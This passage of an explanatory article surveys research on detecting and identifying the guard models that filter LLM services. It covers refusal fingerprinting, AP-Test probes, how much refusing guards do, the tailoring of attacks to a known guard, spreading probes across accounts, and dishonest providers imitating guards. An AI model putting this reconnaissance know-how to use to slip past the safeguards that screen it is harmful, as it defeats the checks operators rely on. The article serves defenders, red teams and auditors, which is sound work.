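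Yang and colleagues also stopped once they had identified the guard. They write on their project page that attacks become far more effective after identification. They cite earlier research on attacks against known guards to support this, but did not measure it on their own services. To measure it, they would have had to attack the same services with and without the result of AP-Test and compare how often the attacks succeeded.

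## Other evidence and what it means for deploying safeguards

AP-Test needs a copy of every guard it looks for, and it observes only whether the service refuses. Other researchers have studied refusals with different kinds of access. Their results help show what an operator can hide and what an auditor can find out.

### Detecting a guard without holding a copy

Hackett and Garraghan's method, published in July 2026, tests whether a service has a guard and whether a particular refusal came from it. The method requires no guard model. It works because blocking often changes more than the answer. When its guard blocks something, a service may return a different response code, repeat a stock sentence, or reply sooner because the LLM never began generating text.

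The tester first sends ten harmless prompts to see how the service normally behaves, then sends three sets of ten malicious prompts covering jailbreaks, toxic content and prompt injection (slipping unauthorised instructions into an LLM's input). The researchers chose malicious prompts that should set off a guard without making the LLM itself refuse. The tester compares the harmless and malicious groups of responses statistically. If they differ in a way that suggests blocking, the tester records the combination of signals as the guard's fingerprint and checks later refusals against it.

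Hackett and Garraghan combined nine guard systems, six ways of returning a block and three LLMs into 162 configurations. With 40 prompts per run, they detected the guard in all 162 and raised no false alarms on unguarded controls. Two simpler approaches did worse. Detection based on response codes and other features of the web traffic was 67% accurate, because some kinds of block did not show up in the traffic. An LLM that judged the text of the responses was 86% accurate, but it also reported a guard in 33% of the unguarded controls. Timing was the weakest of the three signals, since an unguarded LLM may also write shorter answers to malicious prompts.

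The fingerprints also distinguished blocks by the guard from refusals by the LLM on 100 new prompts, with an average F1 score of 98% and perfect separation for five of the nine guards. F1 combines the share of reported blocks that were real with the share of real blocks that were detected.

The 162 configurations reuse the same nine guards and three LLMs, so they are less varied than 162 unrelated systems would be. The evidence on false alarms may be even more limited. A rate of 33% would fit one error in three controls, with one unguarded system per LLM. Garraghan also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to IT Brief UK, he is a professor at Lancaster University and the founder and chief science officer of Mindgard, which offers security testing for AI systems.

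| | AP-Test | Hackett and Garraghan |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the service run this guard or a derivative? | Does it run any guard, and did the guard cause this refusal? |
| What the tester must hold | The candidate's weights | No guard model |
| Prompts | 50 or 100 harmless ones per candidate | 10 harmless and 30 malicious ones |
| Evidence | Number of refusals | Response codes, wording and timing |

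Yang and colleagues call their work the first study of guardrail identification. Hackett and Garraghan, 17 months after the AP-Test preprint, claim the first black-box method of guardrail "reconnaissance". Both claims can be true if reconnaissance means only detecting a guardrail and identification means determining which one it is. But the usual sense of reconnaissance would include AP-Test, so the later claim depends on the narrower definition.

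The two methods could work well together, though neither team tried combining them. AP-Test cannot tell the candidate's refusals from the LLM's own, and a fingerprint of the guard's blocks would let the tester exclude the LLM's refusals from the count.

### How much of the refusing a guard does

A service may run a well-known guard that contributes little to its safety. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how much guards contributed on services they ran themselves. When a guard blocks a prompt, a fixed message replaces the LLM's answer, so each refusal comes from either the guard or the LLM. The researchers counted the fixed messages, used another LLM to count the protected LLM's own refusals, and calculated the guard's share of all refusals.

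The researchers placed WildGuard in front of two open LLMs and found that it accounted for 0%, 41–45% or 99% of refusals, depending on which text it received. When the harmful request was in a part of the input that WildGuard doesn't process, it blocked nothing and every refusal came from the LLM. When it received the text that the attacker had sent, it blocked 28 to 30 of 100 prompts, and the LLM refused another 34 to 44. When it received the plain request behind the attack, it blocked 98, and the LLM refused about one.

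No operator can achieve the 99%, because a deployed guard receives only what the attacker sends. Zhang and colleagues included this case because evaluation software often stores the plain request next to the attack and can easily pass the plain request to the guard by mistake. An operator who chooses a guard based on an evaluation with this mistake will expect too much of it.

The share measures which component refused, not how much harm the guard prevented. A guard's failure to block a request may matter little if the LLM would have refused anyway. But one of the LLMs rarely refused on its own. When the request was in the part of the input that WildGuard doesn't process, attacks on this LLM succeeded 60% of the time without a guard and 59% with WildGuard. A guard that could process that part reduced the figure to 2%. An auditor who confirms that WildGuard is present still needs to check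 which inputs reach it.

Operators can easily get this breakdown from their own records, whereas an outsider has to infer it from the service's behaviour. It would make sense for operators to log which component refused each request, even if users always see the same message.

### Consequences for operators

Operators should not rely on keeping their choice of an open guard model secret. Extending AP-Test's results to live services is an inference, but a cautious operator would assume that attackers can identify the guard and study a copy of it. A proprietary guard is not certain to protect a service either. In November 2025, Yao and colleagues showed that they could approximate the filtering of three commercial services.

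The operator's own tests should therefore include attacks by someone who has the guard's weights, and should use more than one kind of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured how often automated attacks got past a guard model with 8 billion parameters. One attack succeeded in 3% of attempts, while another succeeded in 19% with a thirtieth of the search budget. An operator who had tried only the first would have greatly overestimated the guard.

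Fine-tuning an open guard may not hide its identity, since AP-Test recognised both Aegis models, which are fine-tuned guards. Heavier training might hide it but could also change what the guard catches, so the operator would have to evaluate its safety again.

Uniform refusal messages should make Hackett and Garraghan's method less effective, judging by how it works. If a block looks just like one of the LLM's own refusals, the response code and wording no longer reveal it. A single stock sentence is not enough, because its repetition is itself a signal. AP-Test is unaffected because it relies only on whether a harmless question received an answer, which an operator cannot conceal from the person who asked. A drawback of uniform messages is that honest users learn less about why the service refused.

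Yang and colleagues argue that the field needs guards that are harder to identify, but they did not test any defences. Three defences seem plausible given what is known about the method.

The most direct defense is to reduce the guard's false alarms, which AP-Test depends on. An operator could create probe prompts for its guard and train the guard to label them safe. A tester's public copy of the guard would still flag these prompts, but the service would answer them, so the match score would fall. Users would also benefit if the training reduced false alarms on ordinary questions. The protection would last only while the retrained weights stayed private, because anyone who had them could search for new false alarms.

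The effect of adding a guard of different lineage depends on how the service combines the two guards' decisions. If the service blocks whatever either guard flags, it will still block each guard's probe prompts, so AP-Test should be able to identify both, but an attack tailored to one guard might fail against the other. If the service blocks only what both guards flag, most probe prompts will pass and the guards become harder to identify. But harmful text that only one guard recognises will also pass, which is a serious loss of protection.

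It is also unclear how much protection a second safeguard adds. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around one LLM, including a guard model, filters for odd text and detectors that read the LLM's internal states. The safeguards' failures were correlated, largely because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. None of these pairs included the guard model.

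Stacking safeguards also led to many more refusals of harmless prompts. All seven together refused 83% of 100 harmless prompts, while the worst of them refused 39% on its own. The full stack refused 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused, so some of the extra refusals came from interactions between safeguards. The study did not pair two guard models, so it doesn't show whether combining guard models of different lineage helps. It does show that an operator should measure the complete service before assuming that another layer makes it safer.

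The third possibility is monitoring for unusual queries. Yao and colleagues suggest this and changing the guard's policies over time as countermeasures to their attack, but they tested neither. AP-Test's prompts should be fairly easy to notice because their prefixes are nearly gibberish. Refusing all such text would make every candidate guard test positive, which would hide the real one.

Such a filter need not bother ordinary users much. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, two filters for odd text caused no refusals of harmless prompts beyond those the unprotected LLM already made. But nobody has reported whether these filters would catch AP-Test's prefixes, and a tester might find probe prompts that read more naturally. A tester could also spread the queries over many accounts. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) addresses probing by clients that each look harmless alone, but its experiments use a synthetic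 city-services interface without guard models.

### Uses for testers, owners and auditors

The same methods have legitimate uses. A red team that is wrong about what caused a refusal may spend its time attacking the wrong component, and the operator may then fix something that was not at fault. Hackett and Garraghan designed their method for this problem. AP-Test can also identify the guard, which lets the team reproduce the refusal on its own computer and find out what triggered it. An authorised team could ask the operator which guard is in use, so identification is more useful when the operator has bought the service from a supplier and does not know what is inside.

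A guard's owner could use AP-Test to look for unlicensed copies, as Yang and colleagues propose. But the test cannot distinguish a licensed copy from an unlicensed one, or the original from a close derivative such as Aegis Defensive. A match is a good reason to ask the operator for an explanation but would be weak evidence in a legal dispute.

An auditor might also want to check that a provider really runs the guard it promised. On their project page, Yang and colleagues present AP-Test as a way to audit real safety mechanisms. But a positive result applies only to the queries in the test, and the provider could run the guard for only some customers.

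### Could a provider imitate a guard?

An audit differs from the published experiments because the provider may have a reason to cheat. Running a guard costs money, and a provider that has promised one might try to pass the test without it.

There is evidence that providers could do something similar with LLMs. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, June 2026) studies a dishonest provider that sells access to a strong LLM but serves a weaker, cheaper one. Its method, GhostPrint, fine-tunes the weaker model to answer fingerprinting queries as the stronger one would. The provider knows what kind of queries to expect and how the auditor will judge the answers, but has not seen the exact queries.

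The results depended heavily on the fingerprinting test. After GhostPrint, one test accepted a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as the 7-billion-parameter version 95% of the time, and accepted the real 7-billion-parameter model 92% of the time. Another test, which compares the statistical distribution of the answers, accepted the smaller model 23% of the time and the real one every time. Imitating a model from another family was harder on some tests, with success rates of 0% and 6% on the first test.

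The imitation didn't make the weaker model more capable. The weaker model scored 38% on a general knowledge benchmark, about the same as before, while the larger model scored 59%. A service that imitated a guard could likewise refuse the probe prompts and still let harmful text through.

These experiments concern LLMs, and nobody has reported a comparable attack on guard identification. Guards may be easier to imitate, however. Zhang, Li and Wang trace the weakness to small sets of queries and simple methods of judging the answers, and AP-Test has both. An impostor guard would also have to reproduce only a verdict, rather than an LLM's writing style. A provider might not even need to train the impostor, because it could pass the test by refusing anything that resembles gibberish.

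Auditors can make this harder by creating new probe prompts for each audit and by using control prompts and other candidates to expose blanket refusals. They can also send ordinary harmful and borderline texts and compare the service's decisions with those of their own copy of the guard. Matching the real guard on all of these would take a provider considerable effort, and running the guard might cost less.

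Hardware can provide stronger evidence if the provider cooperates. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run the guard's code in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that can sign a statement of exactly which program it ran. The user checks the signature and compares the program with the published code. In simulated attacks, this check detected every change to the guard's code, the signed statement or the response.

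The researchers tried this with Llama Guard 3. A guard check took about 30% longer than on an ordinary server, and the server cost 18.5 times as much, though still only 19 cents per hour. The program called Llama Guard 3 through an outside company's interface, so the signature proved that the program had made the call, but users had to trust that company to run the right model.

Jin, Duan and colleagues also warn against presenting such a proof as evidence that a service is safe. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe texts in their test, and a malicious provider could look for ways around the guard while truthfully proving that it runs. Attestation works only if the provider sets it up, whereas an auditor can run AP-Test on any service that accepts queries.
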